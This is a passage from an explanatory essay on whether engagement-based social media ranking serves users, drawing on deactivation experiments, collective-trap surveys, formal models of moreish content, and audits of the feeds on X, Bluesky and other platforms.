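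Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested whether these valuations change after a month without the product. They paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. According to the American Economic Association, participants wanted an average of $180 to quit for a month. The median was $100, so some people wanted far more than most. After a month away, participants valued Facebook $14 to $18 less, a drop of roughly a tenth. If the $180 had mostly reflected habit, a month without Facebook should have reduced it much more.

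### Quitting made people slightly happier

The same experiment increased participants' well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment from before the 2020 presidential election. Meta's researchers worked on it with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis and text. The sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and offered the others $25 to stay off for the first week only. After the election, they asked both groups how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

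The longer break from Facebook improved a combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and the longer break from Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Both effects are small compared with the average improvement of 0.27 from psychological interventions in a review the researchers cite, which is more than four times the Facebook effect.

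People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if people put their phones down. It also included only people willing to quit for $25 a week. Many of the keenest users would have refused that amount, judging by the average of $101 a month for Facebook.

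People can want $100 or more to give up Facebook even though it makes them a little less happy, because they use it for reasons other than their mood. People who quit in 2018 knew less about the news, for instance, and someone might reasonably put up with a slightly more anxious month to stay informed. Those who quit may also have overestimated what they would miss, since they valued Facebook less after living without it.

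### Worth having and still overused

One evening, Carla plans to watch for half an hour and watches for two hours. Suppose that by her own judgement in the morning, the first half-hour is worth $2 to her, and each of the three half-hours after it leaves her 40 cents worse off because she will be tired the next day. Overuse costs her 3 × $0.40 = $1.20, but she is still $2 − $1.20 = $0.80 better off than she would be without the app.

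If a researcher offers to pay Carla to give up the app for an evening, she will ask for at least 80 cents. This shows that she prefers having the app to not having it, but not that she wants to spend two hours on it, because quitting would take away the half-hour she enjoys along with the 90 minutes she regrets. An effective time limit would be worth more to her than the app is now.

From their experiment with payments and time limits, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks. Scaling that up to a year and to the 254 million Americans who used social media in 2025 gives the national loss:

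$4.62 × (52 / 3) ≈ $80 per person per year

$80 × 254 million ≈ $20.3 billion per year

Even the lowest estimate of the surplus from a single platform is more than twice this loss. The loss is small partly because much of the extra viewing is only slightly unwanted, since an hour that someone would rather have spent asleep can still be mildly entertaining. People spend 48 minutes a day more than they would choose, or nearly 17 hours over three weeks, so the average loss is about 28 cents an hour.

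The $20.3 billion figure is rough because it depends on simplifying assumptions in the researchers' model and extrapolates from about 2,000 volunteers in 2020 to every American user five years later. It also covers only the cost of people's own overuse, though they may lose something through other people's use too.

### Quitting alone and quitting together

Suppose everyone at a university arranges parties on Instagram. A student who leaves will miss some of them, so she stays, though she would be happier if nobody used it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for preferences like hers among American undergraduates in the summer of 2023. Their main sample had 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok. A separate sample had 235 Instagram users but only 25 non-users.

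They first measured how much users would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept using theirs. A computer offered each student a sum, then raised or lowered it after each answer until it had narrowed the student's price to a $20 range. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, and about 90% of users wanted some payment. A platform could fairly cite these results as evidence that students value its product.

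The researchers then told users to suppose that every participating student at their university had also been offered money to deactivate. The average price users asked fell to $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram, because the apps were worth less to them with fewer fellow students on them.

Finally, each student chose whether all the participating students, including themselves, would deactivate or none would. The researchers said they would pay the others just enough to make up for the loss, so that nobody had to worry about harming them. With no payment for themselves, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users chose to have everyone deactivate.

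To find out how strongly these students felt, the researchers offered them money to keep the accounts running instead, starting with a random sum and again adjusting it after each answer. Students who wanted to keep the platform on were offered money to switch it off. On average across both groups, TikTok users would give up $24 to have everyone deactivate, and Instagram users would give up $6. Non-users would give up more, $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

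### Why no one's clicks can show this

Combining the averages for TikTok users shows how the results fit together. The table gives the value of each situation to the average user, compared with a university where nobody uses TikTok:

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have quit |
|---|---|---|
| She uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| She doesn't | −$79 | $0 |

The −$79 is the −$24 that users were already at, minus the $55 they wanted for quitting alone. The average user is better off on TikTok whatever others do, because −$24 is better than −$79 if the others use it, and $39 is better than $0 if they don't. But when everyone follows this reasoning, they all end up at −$24 instead of the $0 they would have had if nobody had used it, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

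A student can choose on her own to open TikTok, close it or accept money to quit, but she can't choose what other people do. Her clicks and the $55 she would ask for to quit therefore show only that she prefers using TikTok to being left out while others use it. Another student might get $55 of enjoyment from TikTok and not care at all what others do. Both would use the app in the same way and ask for the same payment, even though the first wishes it didn't exist and the second would miss it.

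A platform can find out whether someone likes chess lessons by offering her one, but it can't offer her the option of everyone else quitting. Better self-control wouldn't help either, because a student could use the app exactly as she had planned and still wish that the whole university would quit.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, describes how such a trap can develop. The first people to join a platform mostly like it. As it grows, people who stay away miss more, and some of them eventually join just to avoid being left out. Rising user numbers could therefore mean that more people like the platform, or that staying away has become more unpleasant.

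The students' habits fit this account fairly well. Daily TikTok users wanted $23 more to quit alone than less frequent users did, and for Instagram the difference was $14. The link between daily use and how much students valued the platform's existence was weaker and less certain.

### How far can we trust the answers?

The students in the study had never experienced a university-wide break from TikTok, so they had to imagine one. Bursztyn and colleagues told them it would happen if more than two-thirds of the students at their university joined. Only about 7% of students at these universities belonged to the panel that supplied the participants, and the researchers never came close to the two-thirds threshold. They admit that their wording may have bordered on deception. Still, participants in the Instagram study put the chance of a break at about 45% on average, and those who thought it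 more likely did not value the platform more highly.

The $39 in the table is a little strange, because it means that students would like TikTok best if they could keep it while most of their fellow students left. Perhaps they enjoy being among the few who know the latest trends, mainly want to watch strangers, or found the scenario hard to picture. If the figure is right, an agreement to quit together would be fragile, because about 70% of users would still want money to stay off after everyone else had received an offer to leave.

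Some students may dislike technology companies or seeing people on their phones. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment with 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps. These students valued the apps less when choosing for everyone than when choosing for themselves, which suggests part of the drop for Instagram has nothing to do with being left out. But the drop was significantly larger for Instagram. Maps kept a clearly positive value, and only 5% of these students said they would prefer a world without it.

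Students could also give answers as low as minus $200 in the last step, but no lower than zero in the first, which could have made the fall in value look bigger. The researchers therefore recalculated the first step on the extreme assumption that everyone who wanted no payment to quit alone would have paid over $200 to do so. The average value was still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

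Students' reasons for staying give mixed support to the idea that fear of missing out keeps them on apps they wish didn't exist. Among Instagram users who would prefer a world without it, 76% mentioned this fear when asked why they still used it. For TikTok the figure was 40%, and a third mentioned addiction. But when the researchers asked Instagram users how they would feel if they alone quit, those who wished it gone were no more likely to mention missing out than those who didn't (38% and 41%). About a third of those who wished it gone said they wouldn't much mind quitting alone. If so, it is hard to see what keeps them there other than habit or temptation.

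The results also depend on the question. Of TikTok users, 60% chose a four-week break for everyone, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. For Instagram the order was reversed, as 46% chose the break and 57% preferred a world without it. Individual students' answers to the two questions were strongly correlated, but the percentages vary too much between questions to support a precise claim about how many people are trapped. A four-week break during the summer holidays is also a much smaller change than the end of TikTok.

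More than half of the Instagram users who started the survey declined to take part in the deactivation study. Of those who declined, 39% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still high for a product that people use voluntarily. But all of them were students, and adults who use Facebook to follow their grandchildren may feel differently.

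Self-control problems and other people's use may also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's overuse makes a platform harder for her friends to avoid, they will use it more too, which will strengthen their habits. The researchers' $20.3 billion estimate leaves out this effect.

People can sometimes reveal a collective preference by promising to do something only if others do it too. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same school and year have signed, and more than 145,000 families have joined since 2017. Without it, some of these parents would probably have bought a phone so that their child wasn't the only one without one, and they would have appeared in the sales figures as willing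 customers.

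## How can more engagement leave a user worse off?

The students who wanted everyone off TikTok were stuck because of what other students did. Using an app more can also leave people worse off when other users have no effect on them, even if the company running it wants only to make them happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to explain how.

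A guest at a party finishes a bowl of potato chips, so the host concludes that he wants more and refills it. The guest finishes those too, and goes home wishing he had eaten fewer. The host meant well but made things worse by assuming that what the guest ate showed what he wanted. If the bowl had held salad, the same conclusion would probably have been right.

Like this host, the platform in the model wants to make its users as well off as possible but can see only how long they stay.

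### Two phases of a session

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers: an impulsive System 1, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a forward-looking System 2, whose preferences count as the user's real ones. The names come from psychology, but the model draws more on economists' theories of conflicting selves, including Laibson's work on present bias.

Suppose Sam opens a feed of short videos. While he still wants to watch, each video is worth v to him on average. After each one, he wants another with probability q, which the researchers call the span of the content. There is also a probability p that the video hooks him, so that he goes on to the next without considering whether to leave. They call p the content's moreishness, after "moreish", a British word for food that is hard to stop eating. Each video also takes time that Sam could have spent on something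 else, and we can set the value of that time, W, at 1.

In the first phase of the session, Sam wants to watch. He watches one video, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of videos in this phase is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q). Each video gives him a net gain of v − 1. It doesn't matter whether any of them hooks him, because he would have stayed anyway.

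The second phase begins when he has had enough. He would now like to leave, but he stops to consider it only when a video fails to hook him. The last video he wanted leads to one more with probability p, that one leads to another with probability p again, and the expected number of extra videos is p + p² + … = p/(1 − p). He gets nothing from these and loses 1 on each. Adding the two phases gives:

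expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, Sam doesn't open the app. The model assumes he knows how his visits tend to go, even though he can't control them once they start.

### Two changes that look the same

Let v be 1.5 throughout. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, Sam watches ten videos that he wants and one that he doesn't. He gains 5 from the ten and loses 1 on the other, for a total of 4. The platform then tries some changes:

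| Feed | p | q | Videos per session | Sam's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 (he quits) | 0 |
| Longer span | 0.5 | 0.93 | about 15 | about 6 |

The second and fourth feeds would both look like improvements in an A/B test against the original feed, because sessions are longer. But the second reduces Sam's utility by three-quarters, while the fourth increases it by about half. Testing on a million people like Sam would make the platform more certain about the session lengths, but it still wouldn't know whether the change had left them better or worse off.

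The third feed shows how the mistake can go unnoticed. As p rises from 0.5, sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.83, where Sam watches 15 videos and his utility is exactly zero. If p rises any further, a visit is worse for him than staying away, so he quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user zero utility. They compare this to a heavy user who suddenly announces that they are deleting their account.

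Real users would not all leave at the same point, because some have better alternatives than others. Sam's utility can also be written as v/(1 − q) minus W times the session length, which is 15 − 11W on the original feed and 15 − 14W on the second. Suppose three users have a W of 0.8, 1.05 and 1.3. On the original feed, all three stay and watch a total of 33 videos. On the second feed, the user with a W of 1.3 leaves and the other two watch a total of 28. The average session among those who use the feed rises by 27%, but total viewing falls, so a platform that also counts the people who left would see a warning sign. It might still miss that the visit is now barely worthwhile for the user with a W of 1.05.

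None of this depends on advertising. A browser plugin written by a volunteer to improve people's feeds would make the same mistake if it had only engagement data to work with. A platform that earns money by the minute has less reason to look for the mistake, of course, and the researchers accept that profit may be a large part of the problem with real platforms. But removing the advertisements wouldn't tell a platform whether it was serving chips or salad. (The paper's acknowledgements thank YouTube's Cristos Goodrow.)

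### The content manifold

A platform can't set p and q directly, but it can choose more sports clips, shorter videos or livelier openings and measure the effect on session length. Each choice gives the feed some combination of p, q and v that the platform can't observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations the platform can reach the content manifold. Whether engagement is a good guide depends on the shape of this set.

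In the simplest case, no video is moreish, and better videos have both a higher value and a longer span. Session length and utility then rise together, so a platform that maximises one also maximises the other. The opposite case is Sam's second feed, where the platform can change the videos only by making them more moreish.

A video that is hard to stop watching may often be more fun too. Suppose v = 1.5 + p, so that more moreish videos are also worth more, and q stays at 0.9. With p at zero, Sam watches ten videos and gets a utility of 5. With p at 0.7, he watches about 12 and gets 9.7, which is close to the best he can do. With p at 0.93, he watches 23 and gets only 1. Some moreishness is therefore good for him, and up to a point longer sessions do mean that he is better off. But session length keeps rising after his utility has started to fall, so the platform gets no signal to stop raising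 p.

The researchers prove that when the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best feed available, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span but a lower value. The second can happen even to someone with perfect self-control. For example, if no video ever hooks the woman with the dripping tap, she watches an average of two videos from a clear tutorial (v = 3, q = 0.5) and gets a utility of 4. With a rambling series (v = 1.3, q = 0.9), she wants every episode because the tap is still dripping, so she watches an average of ten and gets a utility of 3.

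Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For example, suppose that p is never above 0.05, that v is always within 0.02 of 1.5, and that the user would watch about ten videos on the feed that is best for her. Her utility on that feed would be about 5, and by their formula she would lose at most about 0.5 if the platform maximised session length instead. These conditions are hard for a whole platform to meet, but parts of one may come close. Few people watch calculus videos compulsively, for instance, and on a poster about the model, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the calculus tutorial with the most views might simply be the best one.

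### Autoplay, breaks and longer menus

Autoplay raises p without changing any of the videos, because it makes viewers less likely to stop and decide. The effect is larger when the videos are already moreish. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the expected number of unwanted videos from 0.25 to 0.43, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the number from 4 to 9. So if autoplay greatly increased the viewing of celebrity gossip but hardly affected science videos, the gossip would probably be more moreish.

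The Netflix experiment by Schaffner and colleagues is the closest thing to a real test. People who turned autoplay off watched 21 minutes less per day than the control group, and their sessions were about 17 minutes shorter. In the model, a lower p cuts only unwanted viewing, so nobody would miss those minutes. The participants' own views were mixed. Before the experiment, 95% agreed that they controlled how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% disagreed that they liked shows to play automatically.

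However, the model leaves out some harmless reasons for the difference. Several participants said they used Netflix to relax or fall asleep. Autoplay can add an hour to the log of someone who is asleep, which is unwanted in a sense but does them no harm.

A suggested break works in the opposite direction. Kleinberg and colleagues treat it as an item with low value and low moreishness that leaves the user's interest in the feed intact. They also show that a feed with several kinds of item behaves like one with a single kind that has the average p, q and v, so we can work out what breaks would do for Sam. Suppose every tenth item, on average, is a break that takes as long as a video, is worth nothing and never hooks him. On the feed with p = 0.8, his utility rises from 1 to about 1.3. On the feed with p = 0.5, it falls from 4 to about 3.1, because he was mostly watching things he wanted and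 the breaks waste his time. A shorter break would lower his utility less, but requiring the same breaks everywhere would still help some users and leave others worse off.

The model also applies to menus, with some changes. When Sam has to pick the next video himself, the choice interrupts system 1, but each thumbnail has some chance of tempting him. If that chance is 10%, at least one of three thumbnails will tempt him 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and at least one of twelve will do so 72% of the time. A longer menu also improves the best option available to him when he chooses carefully. In the researchers' calculations, the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. They also found a case of the reverse, because more options made the user pickier and he left sooner for fear of getting sucked in. The model therefore gives no general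 reason to prefer short menus.

### Can users train the feed?

A user who understands this could try to train the platform by refusing to open tempting items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) adapts the model to examine when this would work. In this version, system 2 decides whether to open an item, and system 1 decides how long to stay with it.

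One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose the singer keeps her listening for 20 minutes on average and calm music for five. If she accepts everything, a platform that maximises listening time will always recommend the singer. To get calm music instead, she has to refuse the singer more than three-quarters of the time, so that each recommendation of the singer yields less than 0.25 × 20 = 5 minutes of listening on average.

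Each time a user refuses a song, she misses music she would have enjoyed a little, and she benefits only later. Shirali proves that users who look ahead beyond a certain threshold can make the algorithm serve their interests, while the algorithm steers the rest towards its own objective. The threshold can be high, partly because the platform interprets each user's behaviour in light of what other users do.

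A button that takes a little effort to press and only signals disinterest would lower the threshold considerably. It would work only if the platform acted on the signal, and EU officials say TikTok's "not interested" button stopped having an effect after a while.

### Losing out without temptation

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model users who have no inner conflict and always choose whatever they like best at the time. The researchers still find a large gap between engagement and utility, because the platform counts whether users chose something, not how much they liked it.

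In each round, the platform recommends two items and the user picks one of them or does something else. A popular item is worth 1 to everybody. In one version, a niche item is worth 99 to one user in 100 and −1 to the rest, so its average value is zero, the same as the average for doing something else. The appeal of each option varies randomly, so people don't always make the same choice.

If both items are popular, each user picks one of them 84% of the time. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, that share falls to 76% for the 99 users who dislike niche items and rises to almost 100% for the one who loves them. However much she loves them, her engagement can't exceed 100%, so it rises by at most 16 percentage points, which hardly changes the average. The platform therefore maximises engagement by never showing niche items. Like this user, Maya misses out, because her app never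 offers the chess lessons she would love.

Besbes and colleagues propose a way to find fans of niche items without losing much engagement. The platform starts by showing each user one popular item and one niche item, and switches to two popular items as soon as the user's choices make them less likely to be a fan than they seemed at the start. About 91% of people who dislike niche items will pass over the first one they see, so most of them get a worse pair of items for only one round. If the platform values each round 99% as much as the one before, and fans are very rare, this policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and increases utility by 53%. If the platform values only the current round, engagement falls by 10.6% and utility rises by 29%.

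The 53% figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The rarer the fans of niche items are in this model, the more each of them gains, so finding them always adds about 1 to the average user's utility, which starts at 1.86. Someone who values niche items at 99 is also very easy to identify, because she almost never turns one down. The researchers found a similar pattern in simulations where the platform knew less and tastes varied more smoothly, provided that few users liked niche items, but they had no data from real users. On real platforms too, a click looks the same whether someone is mildly amused or has found a lifelong interest, so a platform that counts clicks will tend to undervalue the lifelong interest.

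### When one more recommendation does harm

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) returns to temptation, but models which item a person picks instead of how long the session lasts. Each item has an enrichment, the value the person really gets from it, and a temptation, its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two, which may be something outside the platform.

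Suppose Nina gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75 when she chooses, and that a game on her phone is always available:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game on her phone | 1 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Lecture | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Prank video | 2 | 6 | 5 |

If the platform recommends only the lecture, which would do Nina the most good, she plays the game and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends the documentary, she watches it and gets 8. If it then adds the prank video, she watches that instead and gets 2. The extra option cuts her enrichment by three-quarters, although in standard theory it can't hurt her because she can ignore it. Her click on the prank video also looks like proof that the platform was right to include it.

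One of the paper's authors had an experience like Nina's with the lecture. The first DVD the author ordered from Netflix was *Lawrence of Arabia*, and the author returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there were fewer alternatives.

Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knew all these values would do best to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user does something else. The best recommendation therefore depends on what the user would otherwise do. Someone who would otherwise gamble online should get a video tempting enough to hold them, such as an episode of the popular science show *MythBusters*. A student who ought to be revising should get something dull, or nothing, so that they go back to work, though few companies would want to do this.

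The researchers tested their method on 1,000 simulated users. It beat recommendations based on clicks, ratings, pure temptation or pure enrichment, even when it had to estimate the hidden values from choices and ratings. When the alternatives outside the platform were tempting but of little value, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, because it kept users away from something worse. So even where temptation distorts choices, a platform may do more good by following clicks than by recommending valuable films that users don't watch.

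Another test used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks, and they assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment. They then used their own model to predict how people would respond to each method. The test shows that their method works well if people behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't show whether people behave that way.

### Why should system 2 count as the real self?

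The conclusions about Sam and Nina depend on siding with their reflective selves. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a reason to do so. People have desires about their own desires, so a smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) uses this idea to argue that people are being themselves when they act on the desires they endorse, and that recommender systems frustrate these desires by relying on behaviour. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and really wants to paint. She goes to work every day, so anyone who looked only at her attendance would think she loved the law.

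Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this way of correcting people's choices. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and assumes that the agent is rational without explaining how it thinks. They also deny that an inconsistency shows which choice was the mistake. In an experiment they describe, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack such as a Mars bar over something like an apple. The time of day they chose was no reason to want a different snack the following week, so some of the choices were mistaken. But the hungrier workers may have overestimated how much they would enjoy a Mars bar, or the others may have forgotten what hunger is like.

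*The Econ Within or the Econ Above* replies that we can make sense of corrected preferences without imagining a person inside the person. It appeals instead to structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together. But the apple and the Mars bar each fit with some of what the worker wants, and coherence alone doesn't tell us which should give way.

In Sam's case, the objection depends on how much his enjoyment of the extra videos should count. The model gives it no weight. If each extra video instead gives him pleasure worth 0.5, his utility on the second feed is 3 rather than 1, and he wouldn't quit until p passed 0.91. He is still worse off than on the original feed, where he would now get 4.5. The conclusion reverses only if the pleasure is worth more than whatever he would otherwise have done with the time. That is plausible for someone with half an hour to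 fill at an airport, but much less so for someone who is losing sleep and has to be up at six.

Anwar and colleagues say that any recommender has to choose which self to serve, so following clicks isn't neutral either. They suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and one based on engagement, and predict that users would always pick theirs. Asking at the start somewhat favours their system, because it consults the reflective self that the system is meant to serve. The same person might choose differently at 11 p.m. But a platform could at least ask, and people sometimes stick with their reflective choice, as most participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues did with their time limits.

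### How moreish are real feeds?

Lerman writes that behavioural signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, which would mean that p is high on many platforms. That may well be true, but p needs to be measured. We can't calculate it from the Netflix experiment, which didn't separate wanted minutes from unwanted ones. We also can't use Allcott and colleagues' estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, because it covers whole days rather than single sessions and includes the effect of habit.

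Kleinberg and colleagues say their model leaves several questions open, including what properties the content on existing platforms has. They also make simplifying assumptions that would matter when fitting the model to data. They assume that p stays the same throughout a session, that each video is independent of the one before, and that past viewing doesn't change what people want later. Real feeds put their most promising videos first and adapt to every swipe, and people form habits. The researchers did test one simplification by letting interest fade steadily instead of ending at a random moment, and the modeled users behaved in much the same way.

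A platform could roughly estimate p by asking people how much of their time on it they hadn't wanted to spend. If Sam said one video in 11 was unwanted, that would suggest a p of about 0.5, while four in 14 would suggest 0.8. None of these papers has such figures for a real feed, so we can't say which of Sam's two feeds TikTok resembles more.

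## Do people value what engagement-based ranking selects for them?

Researchers can ask people about the posts in their feed instead of inferring the feed's worth from how long they stay. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2025.

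A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm picked for each participant, and covered the page so that nobody read them before answering questions. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, usually around 20, in random order.

### Separating the algorithm from the user

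Earlier studies found that emotional tweets get more engagement. The algorithm may promote such tweets, but users may also choose to follow people who post them.

Suppose Leila follows several angry political commentators. Three of the ten newest tweets from accounts she follows are angry, compared with five of the ten tweets the algorithm picked. Her choice of accounts can explain three of those five, since she would see that many without any ranking, but it can't explain the other two.

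Leila may still like the angry tweets best. She could follow a columnist but couldn't ask for only the columnist's rants, so the algorithm's choices might reflect a preference she had no way to express. So the researchers asked readers, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If people wanted the extra anger, the angrier feed should have scored better on this question.

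The algorithm also partly shapes the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after they stopped using the ranked feed. Comparing the two feeds on one day may therefore understate what ranking does over several years.

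### Angrier tweets, hardly more welcome

The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, which Milli and colleagues call out-group animosity, by 0.24. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed out-group animosity, compared with 38%.

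The researchers had expected the algorithm's tweets to make readers feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep people coming back. Readers felt slightly happier (0.12 standard deviations), but they also felt angrier (0.27), sadder and more anxious.

People slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18. If we score the answers as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", a standard deviation can't be larger than 1. The overall gain is therefore equivalent to at most six answers in 100 moving up one step, such as from "indifferent" to "yes", and the loss for political tweets to at most 18 in 100 moving down one step.

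In this audit, the claim that engagement-based ranking shows people things they don't want holds for political tweets but not for the feed as a whole. The algorithm presumably did better with jokes and hobbies, where reacting to a tweet more often means wanting more like it. Still, the overall gain is very small for a system that had so much data about each user, and Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking increased the time people spent on the site.

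Gauthier and colleagues found a similar gap when they assigned X users to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 users in their main sample, 24% used the chronological feed at the start, although the ranked one was the default. Many of these users had presumably decided against the ranked feed earlier, but when they switched to it, their engagement still rose by 0.14 standard deviations, with no significant change in well-being. For people who switched the other way, engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and well-being again didn't change significantly.

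### A feed built from people's own answers

Milli and colleagues also worked out what each person's feed would have looked like if it had been ranked by their answers. Suppose Leila said yes to seven of her 20 tweets, was indifferent to six and said no to seven. Her new feed of ten would contain the seven she wanted and three picked at random from the six she was indifferent to.

These feeds contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because they left out tweets from the reader's political opponents. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side and about as much towards the other.

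The researchers found a way to reduce this side effect. In Leila's case, they would fill the last three places with the least hostile of the six tweets she was indifferent to, which by her own account would leave her no worse off. Their method greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side than the existing feeds did.

A platform might do better still, since it could choose from thousands of tweets, including civil ones from the other side. These feeds drew on only about 20, half of which the engagement-based algorithm had picked. But nobody used the feeds, so we don't know whether people would have enjoyed them or come back.

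### How X's ranking has changed

In 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes. It relied heavily on features engineers had designed by hand. According to PPC Land, the version X published in January 2026 replaces these features with a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from the language model Grok-1.

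X's ranking still depends on predicted engagement. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that political biases once visible in the code are now inside the trained model, where they will be harder for outsiders to check.

The exact figures from the 2023 audit may no longer apply, but the results of a newer study of X's feed by Ziv Epstein and colleagues are broadly consistent with it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that didn't match users' stated values. Epstein noted that replies, which the ranking favours over likes, make up less than 7% of interactions.

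### Other ways to order a feed

Bluesky, a rival to X, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers can test a ranking algorithm there without the company's help. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment with 2,000 American users during the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by engagement, the second was chronological, and the third, which they called diversified, made extreme users and people who post constantly less prominent.

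Before the election, the engagement-based feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and after the election it contained nearly 80% more. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. Yet the engagement-based feed had no significant effect on how much people posted, liked or shared.

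Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from Northwestern's business school, adds that hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with the toxic or outraged posts. This may explain how a feed can fill with posts that most people don't value. Suppose 1,000 people see an insult, and 30 reply while the rest scroll past in irritation. Another 1,000 see a photograph of a heron, which pleases 600 but gets only 20 likes. An algorithm that ranks posts by the number of reactions will put the insult first.

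However, an algorithm that accurately predicted each person's reactions would show the insult mainly to the 30 who reply to such things. The researchers built their own imitation of a commercial algorithm, and a large platform's may be better at predicting reactions. It is also unclear how much the diversified feed reduced toxicity just by limiting extreme users. Northwestern University says the feed directly lowered the chance of toxic posts, while Kellogg Insight says it involved no judgement about content. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

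A larger experiment shows that people don't always prefer the alternatives. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, most designed to reduce political hostility. One alternative promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added news from reliable sources.

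The alternative feeds slightly reduced hostility between the parties, but people also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. This decline came mainly from the feeds that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that such posts can be unpleasant to read and may have displaced posts that people valued. A platform could fairly cite this as evidence that its own ranking serves users better than a panel of experts would.

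On average, the alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. On X, they increased it by 0.32 minutes, so X's own ranking did not maximize the time these users spent there, at least on their computers.

### What happens when toxic posts disappear

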